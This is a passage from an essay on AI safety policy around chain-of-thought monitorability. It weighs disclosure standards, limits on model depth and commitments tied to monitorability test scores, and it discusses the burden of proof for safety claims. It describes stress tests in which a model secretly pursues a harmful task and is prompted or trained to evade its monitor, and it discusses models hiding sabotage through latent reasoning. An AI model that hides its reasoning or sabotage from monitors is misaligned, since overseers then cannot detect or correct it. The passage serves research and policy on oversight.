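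Developers would also share their evidence about monitorability, and outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. In one kind of stress test, a model performs an ordinary task while secretly attempting a harmful one. Testers first ask the model to evade the monitor, then improve the prompt, and then train the model to evade it. Redwood would also study misbehaviour that occurs in real use, and check whether a model's largest reasoning steps appear in its chain of thought.

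Each developer would publish a policy that explains which architectures it considers risky, what test results would clear them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

Companies already publish some of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought helps them. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reports all four indicators, but each has been reported by at least one leading developer, which weakens any argument that disclosure is impractical.

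### Limits on architecture or scores on tests

Disclosure does not commit a developer to anything. Safety researchers who want a commitment disagree about whether it should limit the architecture or require a certain score on monitorability tests.

Under a score commitment, a company would use a model, even internally, only if the model could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Testers would first use training or careful prompting to bring out the model's full ability. Supporters argue that latent reasoning matters for safety almost entirely because it could help a model hide sabotage, so a commitment should directly measure whether the model can do so. People who expect interpretability to make latent reasoning readable could also sign the commitment, since their models would pass if they were right. A company whose model failed could improve its monitor or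 undo the change that caused the failure.

Those who prefer a limit on architecture doubt that a company would do this. By the time a model fails, the company has spent a lot training it and badly wants to use it. Staff would argue over whether the testers had pushed the model unfairly hard, or whether some light retraining had fixed the problem. Tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to include, while a readable chain of thought may reveal others.

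Evidence from tests may also arrive late. Suppose two designs can both solve five-minute problems without writing, but the length of problem they can solve this way doubles every nine months in one and every five months in the other. A test at the start finds no difference. After 27 months the first design can solve 40-minute problems and the second can solve problems of about three and a half hours, by which time the company may have built its whole product line on the second. Supporters of test scores reply that it is easier to persuade a company to drop a design with clear evidence than to forgo one because of a theory.

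The Astra episode shows a weakness of relying on architecture alone. By OpenAI's account of Astra's depth, a limit of ten times would have allowed the model, even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A score could have shown the decline whatever its cause. But once people have agreed which states count as readable, a depth limit is easier to check before training and harder to reinterpret afterwards.

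The two commitments work better together. A company can use a depth threshold to decide which designs need stringent tests before it scales them up, then use the test results to decide whether to go ahead with those designs. Redwood comes close to this in its third request, which is for developers to name the risky architectures and the evidence that would clear them. Ordinary models would still need routine tests, because monitorability can decline without a change in architecture.

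### Who has to prove what

Any such rule has to say what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem, put the burden of proof on whoever says that a system is safe. They suspect that nobody can reliably predict the actions of a system much more intelligent than its makers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. No intelligent system can know with certainty what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons.
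2. If a fairly simple procedure could predict whether a very intelligent system would act safely, the system could run that procedure on itself and learn the outcome in advance.
3. So no such procedure exists.

The conclusion is stronger than most safety decisions require. A safety case has to show that the probability of catastrophe is below a threshold, which doesn't require predicting each decision with certainty. A developer can also sometimes avoid predicting decisions altogether by limiting what a system can access. A system with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, whatever the system decides. But this reply weakens as systems gain abilities and access, and the argument then gives some reason to distrust confident claims that a highly capable agent will behave well.

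Other arguments for early action are that a missed catastrophe would do far more harm than a false alarm, and that calls for more evidence have delayed regulation before, as with tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and his co-authors discuss these arguments and accept that people should sometimes act on preliminary evidence, but say that no one should describe it as settled, because exaggerated claims draw limited resources away from real problems and damage the field's credibility. Summerfield and his co-authors likewise warn against letting the importance of an outcome influence judgments of how likely it is.

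Experts have been no better than anyone else at predicting when AI advances will arrive, and sceptics can cite this record to argue that forecasts about future architectures are too unreliable to guide policy. The record gives good reason to distrust a rule that depends on latent reasoning arriving in a particular year. It is a weaker objection to conditional claims, which can rest on a mechanism. A company that goes ahead with a new design because nobody has proved it dangerous is also relying on a forecast that the design will be safe enough.

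The amount of evidence a prediction needs depends on the measure it is meant to justify. Suppose a measure would halve a loss of 1,000 units if the prediction is true and have no benefit if it is false. If the measure itself causes a loss of 1 unit, it is worthwhile once the probability of the prediction exceeds 0.2 per cent. If it causes a loss of 100 units, the probability has to exceed 20 per cent. Reporting the depth of a model takes little effort, so even a speculative argument can justify it. A permanent ban on a family of architectures could cause large losses and needs much stronger support.

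So far, no published result shows that a leading model would gain much from ten times the usual depth, so a developer could promise now not to scale up such a design until it has passed agreed tests, and give up little. It would give up far more by making the same promise after a company had trained a successful model of that kind.
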